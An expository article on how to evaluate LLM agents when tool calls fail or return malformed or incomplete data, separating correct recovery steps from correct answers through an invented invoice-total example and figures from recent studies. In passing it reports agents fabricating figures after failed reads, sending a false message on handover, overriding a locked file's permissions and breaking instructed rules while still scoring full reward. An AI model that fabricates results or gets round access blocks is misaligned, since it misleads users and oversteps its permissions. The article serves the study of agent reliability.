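# Right steps and right answers: evaluating LLM agents when tools fail or outputs are malformed

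## Tool calls, faults and recovery

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that gives such a model tools to carry out a task, such as database queries, web services, file reads and shell commands. Tools fail like other software does, for example when a server goes down, a password expires or a reply arrives with half its records missing. The agent then has to try again, try another method, or stop and report the problem. Researchers who test this behaviour can check whether the agent took an acceptable step after the fault (control-flow correctness) and whether its final output is true and meets the request (semantic correctness), and an agent can pass either check while failing the other.

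In an invented example, a user asks an agent to total the eight invoices that a supplier sent in March. The invoices are in the company's accounts system and total 4,000. The agent has to read them with a tool, and the read can go wrong in four ways. It can time out. The accounts system can refuse access. The reply can be in JSON (a common text format for structured data) that is too broken to parse. Or the reply can carry a success code but contain only five of the eight invoices, which total 2,600.

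### The agent loop

The model never runs a tool itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the division of labour: developers specify which operations exist and what form their inputs and outputs take, the model chooses when to call them, and ordinary code does the running. For the invoices the loop goes like this:

1. The orchestrator, which is the program around the model, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a schema, a formal statement of the arguments it takes and their types.
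2. The model writes a structured call: the tool's name, say `read_invoices`, and arguments in JSON, say the supplier's number and the month.
3. The orchestrator parses the call, runs the tool and collects the result.
4. The orchestrator adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole history back to the model.
5. The model writes another call, which returns the loop to step 3, or it writes its final answer.

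OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for its own models. The result usually goes back to the model as a string. Developers choose the format, which may be JSON, an error code or plain prose, and the model interprets whatever it receives.

A model can detect a tool failure only from the text in its history, as *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out. That paper calls the first request that contains a failed tool result the "decision step". At this step, the model can repeat the call, change the arguments, call something else, or answer in text. Claude's interface lets the orchestrator attach an error flag to a result, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, but someone has to write the code that sets the flag. An orchestrator that catches a crash and passes on an empty string hides the failure from the model.

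### Kinds of fault

Engineers distinguished failures, errors and faults long before LLMs. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a service deviates from correct service, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. The failure of one component is an external fault for those that depend on it. When the accounts system returns five of eight invoices, it has failed, but the agent has only encountered a fault and may still deliver the correct answer of 4,000.

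The 2004 taxonomy also divides timing failures, where information arrives too early or too late, from content failures, where the information itself is wrong. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents reach tools. Its timing faults are delayed and dropped responses. Its content faults range from single wrong characters, through wrong words and wrong data types, to an explicit error message in place of a result. An error message counts as a content fault because a response did arrive, but without the requested data. A dropped response leaves the agent waiting until something else interrupts it, which is why the MCP specification recommends timeouts for tool calls.

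For an agent, it probably matters more whether anything signals the fault. Avižienis and colleagues distinguished signaled from unsignaled failures. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) calls a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter loud and a plausible wrong value quiet, and reports that agents miss quiet failures far more often. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured quiet faults in 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Typically, the reply is well formed and has status code 200 (the web's code for success), but the number in it is wrong. Recent papers on agents use "silent" for wrong data that comes without an error, whereas in the 2004 taxonomy a silent failure is one in which no service arrives.

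Faults also differ in how long they last. Iannillo and colleagues define a permanent fault as one that recurs on every call until someone outside corrects it, a transient fault as one that clears up by itself after a short time, and an intermittent fault as one that comes and goes in bursts. One error message may not be enough to tell which kind the agent has met. A retry gives some evidence. Avižienis and colleagues note that if an error recurs, the fault is not intermittent (a category in which they include transient faults).

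Iannillo and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads from open-source MCP tool projects to find out which faults people report in practice. Of the 14,829 threads about failures, 10,393 concerned explicit errors. In the fault profile that the researchers built from the clear cases, 91.3% of faults were permanent and under 1% were transient. The profile very likely understates the share of transient faults, since few people file a bug report when a retry works. The researchers treat the profile as a stress test, not as an estimate of how often tools fail in operation.

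*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts that occur after the server has started or even completed the action. An agent can safely repeat a read, but if the task were to pay the invoices, retrying without checking might pay them twice. Checking first helps, but not always, because some systems show a change only after a delay. An agent that checks too soon sees the old state and concludes that no payment went out.

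### Malformed data and malformed calls

Broken JSON can come from the tool or from the model, and the remedies differ.

When a tool returns malformed output, the model cannot fix the data by rewording its call. The defence is to validate the output. An MCP tool may publish an output schema. If it does, the server must return results that conform to it, and the client program should check that they do. This check catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs. It does not catch a result that contains only five of eight invoices, if those five are valid, unless the schema specifies the expected number.

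Malformed text from the model takes more forms. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, separates output that no parser can read (invalid JSON, missing fields) from calls that name a nonexistent tool, use wrong parameter names or violate the tool's schema. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, reproduces the ToolScan study's longer list, which also includes wrong argument values, too few calls and redundant calls.

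A model can often correct its own invalid call if it receives the error message. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules were once ambiguous about whether it should, and some messages stopped at the client program. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the MCP proposal that resolved the ambiguity, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects past dates. When users gave only a day and a month, the code editor Cursor typically sent a date in 2024, then repeated the same request three times because the model never received an explanation. Under the present rule, the rejection returns to the model as a tool result marked as an error. Anthropic states that Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. OpenAI offers a strict mode that prevents many malformed calls by making calls follow the schema reliably. A call that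 follows the schema can still contain the wrong values, such as the wrong month in a request for invoices.

### Recovery steps

After a fault an agent has six basic moves:

- Retry: send the same call again, unchanged.
- Repair the arguments: correct a wrong name, type or value and call the same tool.
- Switch tool: get the same data by another route, such as an exported spreadsheet in place of the accounts system.
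- Replan: change the remaining steps, for instance by finishing the parts of the job that do not depend on the failed read.
- Stop: end the run and report which step failed and why. The test instructions in *When Tools Fail* (2026) require this once no available tool or approach can do a necessary step.
- Escalate: hand the task, or one decision within it, to a person or another system.

Sometimes the orchestrator, rather than the model, decides how to respond to a failure. It may retry several times before returning anything to the model, or end the run after a fixed number of steps. Iannillo and colleagues ran the same two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. After a failure, the framework built around an explicit plan mostly switched to a different tool, while LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK left the tool loop more often than they retried.

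Which move is reasonable depends largely on how long the fault is likely to last. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, wrote a short guide on this for a second model that supervises an agent. They recommend one or two retries for a transient fault, none for refused access, and a single retry for malformed or partial data, after which the agent should treat the data as unavailable. Applied to the invoices, with the quiet case filled in, that gives:

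| What happens to the read | Kind of fault | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| It times out | Timing; loud; often transient | Retry once or twice, then try another source or report that the invoices are unavailable |
| The system refuses access | Content; loud; permanent until someone grants access | Do not repeat the call; use another permitted source, or stop and tell the user |
| The reply is broken JSON | Content; loud once a parser rejects it | Retry once, then try another source or report the problem; do not guess the missing figures |
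| Five invoices arrive, total 2,600, with a success code | Content; quiet | Compare the count with eight; look for the other three; failing that, say that the total is incomplete |

Researchers do not quite agree on the second row. *Same Error, Different Recovery* treats a permission denial as something no agent can fix, so the correct action is to stop calling and tell the user. Kaynar and colleagues also accept using an alternative source. A third possibility is that an agent with a command line can sometimes change the permissions on a locked file, which Kaynar and colleagues normally block in their experiments. When they lifted the block on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct results rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from zero to 4.2%. Whether an agent should change the permissions is a separate issue, because a file may be locked accidentally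 or deliberately and the error message looks the same.

The last row is the hard case because no error prompts the agent to act. Avižienis and colleagues describe fault tolerance as detection followed by recovery, and here the agent has to do the detection itself. The user happened to mention eight invoices, so a count can show that some are missing. If the user had asked for "the March invoices", the reply would have looked complete, and only a second source, such as a list of invoice numbers, could have shown otherwise. Kaynar and colleagues recorded a similar case in which a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750.

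### Fault injection

Natural failures are unpredictable and rarely repeat, so researchers cause them on purpose. Fault injection means producing a chosen error at a chosen point and watching what the system does. It is an old method in software testing and is related to chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately disrupt cloud services to see whether they degrade gracefully. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) adapted fault injection to agents by wrapping a thin layer of code around each tool call. The layer could make a tool unreachable, slow it down, hang it, or alter its answer without changes to the agent or the tool.

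The later injector by Iannillo and colleagues observes a call, decides whether and how to interfere, acts, and records what it did. For the quiet invoice fault, an injector would forward the call to the real accounts system, delete three records from the reply, pass on the other five with the success code unchanged, and log the deletion. The experimenter still has all eight records, and so knows that the answer should be 4,000.

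Kaynar and colleagues built a test bed with real files and databases and a local web server. Each of their 30 tasks specifies a target, and the first call that matches it triggers the fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on each retry with probability one half, so the probability of success within *k* retries is 1 − 0.5^*k*. An agent that gives up after two retries therefore misses, on average, a quarter of the faults that more retries would clear. The other six fault types, including refused access and partial data, persist however often the agent retries.

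A faulted run means little without a clean run, in which the same agent does the same task with no fault. If an agent cannot add up eight invoices in the clean run, its failure in the faulted run is weak evidence about its ability to recover. Iannillo and colleagues also ran a control with the fault injector in place but idle, to check that the injector itself did not cause problems.

The log also matters because an agent may never encounter the fault that the experimenter prepared. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 faulted runs, the agent never made the target call. The partial-data fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the reply already had only one row. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo made a tool hang in 45 runs on GPT-4, a smaller GPT-4 variant and o3. Fifteen of those runs still ended in a correct answer, and in all 15 the model solved the problem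 itself without ever calling the tool.

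## What control-flow correctness and semantic correctness mean

In Iannillo's 15 runs, the model got the right answer without calling the tool, so the runs pass a check of the answer but may well fail a check of the steps. To count such runs, an evaluator needs to score control-flow correctness (C) and semantic correctness (S) as separate yes-or-no properties.

C holds for a run if, after the fault, the agent and its orchestrator took only steps that the evaluator's rules allow in that situation, and the run stayed within its limits on retries, time and cost.

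Semantic correctness (S) holds if everything the run delivered is true and, taken together, meets the request. What the run delivered includes the answer, any records the agent wrote, and anything it told the user about its own actions.

The evaluator has to write the rules for C before the run. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) shows what such rules can look like. Besides the six basic moves, from retrying to escalating, its orchestrator can fetch fresh data or deliver a reduced result. A table pairs each class of failure with suitable actions. For example, a timeout permits a retry after a pause or the use of an equivalent tool, while stale data calls for a fresh retrieval. Every action uses up part of a budget, even if it fails, and once the budget is gone the orchestrator has to deliver a reduced result,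 escalate or stop. An evaluator could check a log against rules like these without knowing the answer to the task, but checking S requires the ground truth, which for the invoices is 4,000 regardless of what the agent saw.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) similarly distinguishes between kinds of step. Looping, branching and error handling are correct if they run exactly as specified, whereas for a summary or a judgement call the specification leaves the correct output open. This distinction doesn't match C exactly, because choosing between a second retry and another source is a judgement call, and sensible rules will often allow either.

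In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) use "control flow" more narrowly. They list three control-flow failures: continuing after the task is complete, stopping before it is, and repeating steps for no reason. They classify incorrect tool calls as "action" failures. C covers both kinds of failure, since repairing a bad call is one of the recovery steps.

### The four cells

Suppose the evaluator turns the advice of Kaynar and colleagues on timeouts and refusals into rules for the invoice task: one or two retries after a timeout before any other step, and none after a refusal. Four runs fill the four combinations:

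| | S holds | S fails |
|---|---|---|
| **C holds** | The read times out. The agent retries once, receives all eight invoices and reports 4,000. | The read times out. The agent retries once, receives five invoices with a success code and reports 2,600. |
| **C fails** | The read times out. The agent abandons the tool and reports 4,000, because that was February's total. | The system refuses access. The agent repeats the same call until it has one step left, then reports 3,500. |

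The user mentioned eight invoices, so one could argue that the agent should have counted them and that the run doesn't belong in the top right cell. If the evaluator adds a rule that the agent must compare the count with the user's number, the run fails C as well. In general, C depends on the rules, so an evaluator who writes more content checks into them will find fewer runs in that cell. The run still fails S, because 2,600 is wrong under any rules.

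In the bottom left cell the agent had no grounds for its answer, and S holds anyway, because S is about truth and not about how the agent came by it. The luck would run out if the supplier had sent a ninth invoice. The agent that retried would probably report the new total, and the one that guessed would still report 4,000. (This is a good reason to vary the data between runs.)

### Runs that end without an answer

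If the system refuses access and the agent stops and tells the user that it could not read the invoices, C holds but S fails, because the user still has no total. The user at least knows to ask somebody else. S also fails when the agent reports 2,600, but the two results are hardly equivalent, because a user who is given that figure may pay the supplier the wrong amount.

Kaynar and colleagues therefore classify runs as correct, fabricated or honest failures. Separating the last two reveals a difference between two of their agents that a two-way score would hide. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6% of faulted runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, but Haiku fabricated in 19.0% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%.

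An agent can report a failure honestly and still have taken the wrong steps. One that gives up after a single timeout may report the problem truthfully, but it fails C. Kaynar and colleagues counted 129 runs on persistent faults in which the agent repeated the same visibly failing call three or more times. Their guide for the supervising model lists this repetition as a known failure pattern. Of those runs, 82.2% ended in honest failure and 7.0% in fabrication.

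They graded only the final answer, so an agent could not be marked correct if it wrote its results to a file and just said it had done so. S as defined above includes the file, so an evaluator would have to open it.

In the calculations below, a run without an answer counts as failing S, and the evaluator reports the share of such runs separately. Whether these runs earn any credit depends on the scoring rules. For example, *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) counts safe non-action as correct when the task's policy requires it.

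### Properties that are easy to mistake for C or S

Valid format is the easiest property to check. In its main experiment, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) intercepts the first tool call an agent writes and replaces one important argument with a wrong value that still fits the schema. For example, London becomes Manchester, a date moves by 180 days, or one patient's identifier becomes another's. The altered call passes a schema check, and the tool returns data about the wrong city or patient. The agent can discover the problem only by noticing that the reply does not match its request. A true answer can also have an invalid format. If a downstream program expects JSON and the agent writes "The total is 4,000", the parser rejects the answer even though the total is correct.

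An agent's claim is grounded if the tool outputs in the run support it. A claim can be grounded but false, like the 2,600, which is the sum of the five invoices that arrived, or true but ungrounded, like the guessed 4,000. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor whose code looks for an answer's main values in the tool outputs and, for sums, averages and counts, recalculates the figure from the retrieved rows. Such code compares the answer with the data the agent received, so it doesn't help when that data is incomplete. On the faults that truncate data, the fabrication rate was 38.3% without the monitor and 40.7% with the version that checked final answers with code alone.

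Compliance with procedure is broader than C, since a procedure also covers steps unrelated to a fault. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) studied 424 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark that compares the final database and the agent's messages with expected results. They used an LLM to extract rules from the agents' instructions and LLM judges to check whether the agents had followed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of 58 runs in which it earned the full reward.

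The most common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which need not affect the result. In 11 instances the agent did a sum itself instead of calling the required calculator; for example, it correctly computed 248 + 259 = 507. Sharma and colleagues ask whether this is a bug or a feature, and observe that designers have no clear way to mark which instructions are mandatory and which are only advice. Anyone who measures C has to decide in advance which instructions to treat as mandatory. To evaluate recovery, they would probably ignore the rule about messages and might keep the one about the calculator.

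Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, object that existing audits of an agent's steps check for the right tools, order and parameters, but not whether the agent passed on the right information. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it meets the benchmark's success criterion but fails at least one of six further checks. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, between 27% and 78% of the successes of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 were corrupt. One of the six checks is whether the agent's actions followed policy, which concerns steps, and another is whether the agent reported the retrieved data accurately, which concerns content. A run can therefore become a corrupt success by failing something like C or by failing part of S, so these figures are not the share of right results that the agents reached by wrong steps.

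In program verification, an older field, a program is partially correct if it produces correct results whenever it terminates, and totally correct if it also always terminates. Manna and Pnueli (1973), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended an earlier method for proving partial correctness so that one proof could establish both correct results and termination. Partial correctness is closest to the absence of wrong answers, and total correctness to S holding in every run. Partial correctness is not the same as S, because a program that never terminates is partially correct. It never produces a wrong result, much as an agent that answers every request with "I could not read the invoices" never gives a wrong answer. Termination is not the same as C either, since the looping agent in the table terminated but its steps were unacceptable. Neither partial nor total correctness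 puts any condition on the steps, and both describe a program's behaviour on all permitted inputs, whereas C and S describe a single run.

### Hard cases

Suppose the system refuses access and the agent hands the task to a colleague in accounts, as the rules allow, with the message "The supplier sent no invoices in March." C holds because escalating was an acceptable step. S fails because the statement is false and the colleague may act on it. This run is not an honest failure, even though the agent never gave a total. A grader could easily miss the problem. *Callability Is Not Operability* takes its outcome labels, one of which is "safely escalated", from the stored state and the log of events instead of the agent's final message. This protects the grader against false claims of success, but the state does not show that a handover message is false.

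A similar problem arises when the database is right but the agent misreports it to the user. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the eight invoices. The server makes the payment, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout. The agent does not pay again, and it tells the user that the payment failed. C holds under rules that forbid repeating a payment blindly. The database is as the user wanted it, but S fails because the user now wrongly believes the payment failed and may pay the supplier by hand. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* lists incorrect final reports among the consequences of such faults.

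The lost confirmation also shows that the rules behind C need to distinguish between kinds of retry. After a timeout, a second request may retransmit the original message, continue the operation already under way or carry out the action again. The benchmark in *Callability Is Not Operability* records these separately, along with any check against the authoritative record. If two orchestrators each send a second request after the timeout, one may pay the supplier twice while the other does not, so a log entry that reads "retried once" is not enough to decide whether C holds.

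Rollback is the hardest case. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose orchestrator includes a controller with an explicit list of states and permitted moves between them. In its example, a scheduling assistant has two subtasks: reading three people's calendars to propose meeting times, then picking one of the times and sending invitations. After the invitations have gone out, the calendar data turns out to have been stale. The controller permits a rollback of the calendar subtask, so the orchestrator rolls it back and reruns it with good data. But the invitations still name the old time, which may not be on the new list. Yang and colleagues conclude that "controller legality does not imply semantic validity".

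They give a proof sketch, which goes roughly as follows. Let *p* be the subtask that produced the list of times, and *q* the later subtask that used the list and committed its own result, the invitations. The result of *q* depends on the output of *p*. Rolling back *p* removes that output. If nothing cancels, corrects or reruns *q*, its result stays in place with nothing to support it. A recovery policy that allows this cannot guarantee that the recovered run is equivalent to a valid one. (It may be, if the second attempt happens to return the same time. The proof rules out only the guarantee.)

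The DART system compares what the failed subtask wrote with what later, committed subtasks read. It blocks the rollback if the two overlap, or if the rollback would go back past an effect that the rules classify as irreversible. If no safe restore point remains, the whole task restarts. The comparison is deliberately cautious, so it may block some harmless rollbacks.

Yang and colleagues tested this on cases in which later steps already depended on finished work. In a navigation task, rolling the failed subtask back to its start counted as a recovery in every run, but no run completed the task. DART instead restored a later checkpoint and completed the task in every run. It repeated a median of one action, compared with 18 for a full rerun. They also reproduced the problem on LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, where a restore invalidated two committed steps of a finished schedule.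 DART blocked the same rollback. The evidence is narrower than the theorem because people had to review and fix the possible restore points beforehand, and the experimenters injected only failures that the orchestrator could detect, so the study did not cover silent faults.

Whether the calendar rollback satisfies C depends on the evaluator's rules. If the rules are just the controller's list of permitted moves, the rollback satisfies C, and the run belongs with the 2,600 in the top right cell. If the rules include DART's check, the rollback fails C too. The same choice arose with the rule about counting invoices, and again it doesn't affect S.

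### What the two rates leave open

Let *c* be the share of runs in which C holds and *s* the share in which S holds. Every run that satisfies S either satisfies C or does not, so *s* is the sum of two parts:

P(S) = P(C) · P(S | C) + P(not C) · P(S | not C)

Here P(S | C) is the share of right results among the runs with acceptable steps, and P(S | not C) is the share among the other runs. A published recovery rate that covers only the steps gives P(C), and therefore P(not C), but neither conditional share. For example, two hypothetical agents could both have *c* = 0.95 and both be right in 20% of the runs in which C fails. If the first is right in 90% of the runs in which C holds, its *s* is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865, while if the second is right in only 30% of them, its *s* is 0.295. Swapping C and S in the formula shows that *s* does not determine *c* either.

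Knowing both rates still does not give the share of runs that satisfy both properties, though it does limit it. This joint share cannot be larger than *c* or larger than *s*. For the lower limit, count the failures: a share 1 − *c* of runs fails C and a share 1 − *s* fails S. If no run fails both, the two groups do not overlap and together take up (1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*) of all runs, which leaves *c* + *s* − 1. A share cannot be negative, so:

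max(0, *c* + *s* − 1) ≤ P(C and S) ≤ min(*c*, *s*)

With *c* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.60, the joint share lies between 0.55 and 0.60. Of 1,000 runs, 600 end in a right result and 50 take unacceptable steps, so at least 550 of the right results come from runs with acceptable steps. Between 350 and 400 runs therefore take acceptable steps but deliver a wrong result or none.

The range is this narrow only because *c* is close to 1. With *c* = 0.70 and *s* = 0.60, it runs from 0.30 to 0.60. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.42, but this is correct only if C and S are independent, and there is little reason to assume they are when faults occur. A long outage can push an agent into a loop and keep it from getting the data, so that both C and S fail, while a truncated reply can spoil the answer even though the steps still look sensible.

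The remedy is to grade both properties on the same runs. Sharma and colleagues' figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet allow this, with their broad notion of procedure standing in for C and the benchmark's reward for S. Of 140 runs, 58 earned the full reward and 10 of those broke no rule, so about 7% met both standards. Reward rates alone would not have shown this. The three models in the study had similar reward rates, from 37.5% to 41.4%, partly because Sharma and colleagues had selected the runs to keep success near 35%. Yet their average scores for following the rules on the order and combination of steps ranged from 59.2 out of 100 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 80.6 for o4-mini.

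## Why recovery scores often say little about the answer

Sharma and colleagues could count the runs that met both standards because they had graded every run twice. Most readers of a recovery score have only one number, and they get from it to the agent's answers by an inference like this:

1. After a fault, the agent took an acceptable recovery step in *r*% of runs.
2. An acceptable recovery step leads to a right result.
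3. So the agent delivers a right result in about *r*% of faulted runs, and if *r* is high, it is reliable under faults.

Evaluators measure the first claim and usually leave the second unstated. In the notation of the last section, the second claim is that P(S | C) is close to 1. In the invoice task, this is reasonable if a retry returns all eight invoices but false if it returns only five.

*PALADIN* (2025), a method for training models to recover from tool failures, reports a correlation of 0.91 between recovery and task success and concludes that recovery is "the direct driver of task completion". The correlation can't establish this. Suppose three agents recovered in 90%, 80% and 70% of runs and succeeded in 50%, 40% and 30%. The correlation would be perfect, yet at least 40% of each agent's runs would have recovered but still failed the task. A stronger model would also probably do better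 on both measures, whether or not one caused the other.

### How a test can make the premise true

Designers can build a test in which the hidden premise, that recovery leads to a correct answer, holds automatically. If a scripted tool returns an error on the first call and the correct value on the second, every successful retry delivers correct data. If a script also replaces the model and copies the tool's value into the answer, it never drops a row or adds up wrongly. If every injected fault produces a visible error, wrong data never enters the run unnoticed. And if the score comes only from the trace (the log of calls and results), nobody compares the answer with the ground truth.

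Babu and Agrawal tested their orchestrator with and without wrong data, so their results show the effect of these choices. The main experiment has 100 synthetic tasks, such as looking up orders or reconciling contradictory documents. The tools are simulated, and a deterministic program replaces the LLM. They inject faults into each eligible tool step at rates from 0 to 0.5. The seven kinds of fault include timeouts, malformed output, partial responses and stale data.

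Across 9,000 runs split among five methods, the self-healing orchestrator completed 98.8% of its tasks. An orchestrator that only retries completed 94.5%, one that replans from the start completed 93.8%, and a fixed workflow with no recovery completed 70.1%. The fixed workflow failed every run that had a fault, so about 70% of its runs must have been fault-free. Fault-free runs raise every method's average. In runs with faults, the self-healing orchestrator's success rate ranged from 75.3% for unavailable tools to 100% for stale or contradictory data.

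Babu and Agrawal count a task as successful when it meets set criteria, including an expected answer, so the score does depend on the result. But wrong answers had almost no way to arise, because all seven kinds of fault gave the orchestrator a signal, even the partial responses and stale data that in practice often arrive with a success code. The rate of silent failures (wrong results returned undetected) was 0.0% for all five methods, including the fixed workflow. When they removed the verifier, which checks results before the orchestrator accepts them, success with faults present stayed at 99.3%.

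In a further 7,200 runs, tools sometimes returned wrong but plausible values. The methods without a verifier returned undetected wrong results in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs. The highest rate came from the self-healing orchestrator with its verifier switched off, the same configuration that had just scored 99.3%. It probably came last by chance, since none of these methods could detect a wrong value. Every failed run was a silent failure, and the recovery rate was zero because nothing triggered a recovery. A quarter of the runs had a fault rate of zero. If none of those failed, the 17.6% becomes about 23% in the runs where a wrong value was possible.

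With the verifier on, the orchestrator completed every task. This result is less impressive because the verifier used the benchmark's own success criteria, which effectively gave it the answers. An orchestrator that totals real invoices has no such answers to check against, which is also why Kaynar and colleagues' code-only monitor did not help with truncated data.

### Scores read from the steps

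*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) reports that its Self-Healing Router was correct in 19 of 19 scenarios. The router keeps a graph of tools in which every connection has a weight. When a tool fails, the router sets the weights of its connections to infinity and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the remaining route with the lowest total weight. If the payment service Stripe is down, for example, the refund goes through Razorpay. The router calls the LLM only when no route is left.

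Bholani compared the router with ReAct, a common design in which the LLM decides every step, and with a LangGraph workflow that has fallbacks for single failures. The 19 scenarios covered customer refunds, travel booking and content moderation. The router and ReAct were both correct in all 19, but ReAct needed 123 LLM calls for its decisions, compared with 9 for the router. LangGraph was correct in 16.

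Bholani gives no formal criterion for "correct", but the cases make the meaning fairly clear. LangGraph's three failures were runs that dropped a step without reporting it. In one, a refund went through while email and text messages were both down, and the customer never heard about it. The router's runs counted as correct if it found another route or escalated openly. When every payment service was down, it asked the LLM for a lesser goal, and the run counted as correct even though the customer got no refund. Scoring runs this way measures C. The tools were mock-ups, the LLM was a deterministic stand-in, and no tool returned incorrect data. Bholani acknowledges all this and writes that the results validate control flow, "not semantic correctness under real tool outputs".

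The moderation scenarios suggest that a recovery score may not reflect whether the answer is right. The router made two tool calls in each of the six scenarios, while ReAct made five or six. The router probably made fewer because a shortest path to the final action has to pass through only one classifier. If so, the router could approve a post with harmless text and a harmful image after checking only the text, and a score based on the route would not change.

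Bholani also argues that silent partial completion is "structurally impossible", because every run ends in either a logged success or an escalation. This holds for tools that are down. But in the published pseudocode, the router moves on whenever a tool call succeeds, without checking the content of the reply. If a read returned only five of the eight invoices with a success code, the run would therefore end as a logged success.

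Strands Agents' *Recovery Strategy Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building and testing agents, scores the steps deliberately. An LLM judge reads the whole trace and chooses one of five scores:

| Score | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Gave up or crashed at the first failure |
| 0.25 | Repeated the same failed action without variation |
| 0.5 | Made a minimal recovery, or met no failure |
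| 0.75 | Retried with variation, or tried other tools |
| 1.0 | Combined retries, fallbacks, escalation and adaptation |

A score of 0.5 or more passes. In one of the documentation's examples, a flight search times out, the agent tries a broader range of dates and fails again, and then it finds hotels and tells the user it couldn't get flights. The agent scores 1.0. The documentation states that the score applies "regardless of outcome" and recommends using it alongside separate evaluators for how much of the task the agent completed and how well it explained the failure.

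The passing score for runs without a failure is a bigger problem. Suppose the injected fault fires in 60 of 100 runs, and the agent passes 30 of those. The other 40 runs pass automatically, so the overall pass rate is 70%, although the agent recovered acceptably in only half of the runs that tested recovery. Quiet faults probably inflate the pass rate too, because a judge that sees five invoices and a success code finds no failure to assess and passes the run. The rubric can also penalise a right step. An agent that stops as soon as the system refuses access follows the advice of Kaynar and colleagues, but it fits the rubric's description of a 0.0.

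A score computed from the trace can still account for content if the evaluator knows what the tools should have returned. The rule in *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) would catch the five invoices because it counts a step as an unresolved failure when the agent does not correct, within that step, a tool error, an invalid reply or a result that the benchmark's reference checker rejects.

Some evaluations ask which recovery step works best. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, show that even a stable answer to this can hide near-total failure. They restarted agents from 12 saved failures in RecoveryBench and tried three actions several times each: retrying, verifying the current result, and replacing the agent. They then measured how often two independent sets of attempts agreed on the best action. For GPT-5.6 Luna with one attempt per action, agreement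 was 85.4%, while the chosen actions succeeded in 1.4% of fresh attempts. All of the agreement came from cases in which every action failed, so that all three tied for best. (More than half of the study's 864 episodes involved a model failing to follow the test's protocol, so the 1.4% is weak evidence about how well these models recover.)

Xu and colleagues also prove that the problem does not go away with more data. Take two equally costly actions that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and let *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ be their results in one round, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Now define a second pair of actions by

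*Y*₁′ = 1 − *Y*₂ and *Y*₂′ = 1 − *Y*₁

The new actions succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. But *Y*₁′ − *Y*₂′ equals *Y*₁ − *Y*₂ in every round, so at every point the same action is ahead in both pairs, and ties occur in the same places. An evaluator cannot distinguish the good pair from the bad one using only a record of winners, however long, and also needs the overall success rate.

### What a recovery rate divides by

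A recovery rate can also mislead because of its denominator. Babu and Agrawal define recovery success as the share of detected failures from which the orchestrator recovered, and they report 27.6% for their self-healing orchestrator. By that definition, it failed to recover from nearly three quarters of the failures it detected, which is hard to reconcile with its completing 98.8% of its tasks.

Another row of the results makes it almost certain that the published recovery rates are shares of all runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. With a looser budget, the orchestrator completed 100.0% of tasks but had a recovery rate of 33.0%. If the rate covered only runs with a detected failure, it would be 100%, because every one of those runs must have recovered for all tasks to succeed.

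The same table gives an estimate of the recovery rate among runs with a detected failure. No failure was silent, so the 1.2% of runs that failed must all have had a detected failure. Adding the 27.6% that recovered gives 28.8% of all runs, so the rate is about 96% (27.6 / 28.8). The same calculation gives 81% for the retry-only orchestrator and 77% for full replanning. The order of the methods does not change, but 96% gives a very different impression from 27.6%. The published figure would also rise if the experimenters injected more faults, as long as the orchestrator kept recovering from them.

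In a small check with an unnamed live model, Babu and Agrawal ran 15 tasks twice with each of three methods. All 90 runs succeeded, even though the recovery rate was 20.0% for the retry-only orchestrator and 46.7% for each of the other two methods.

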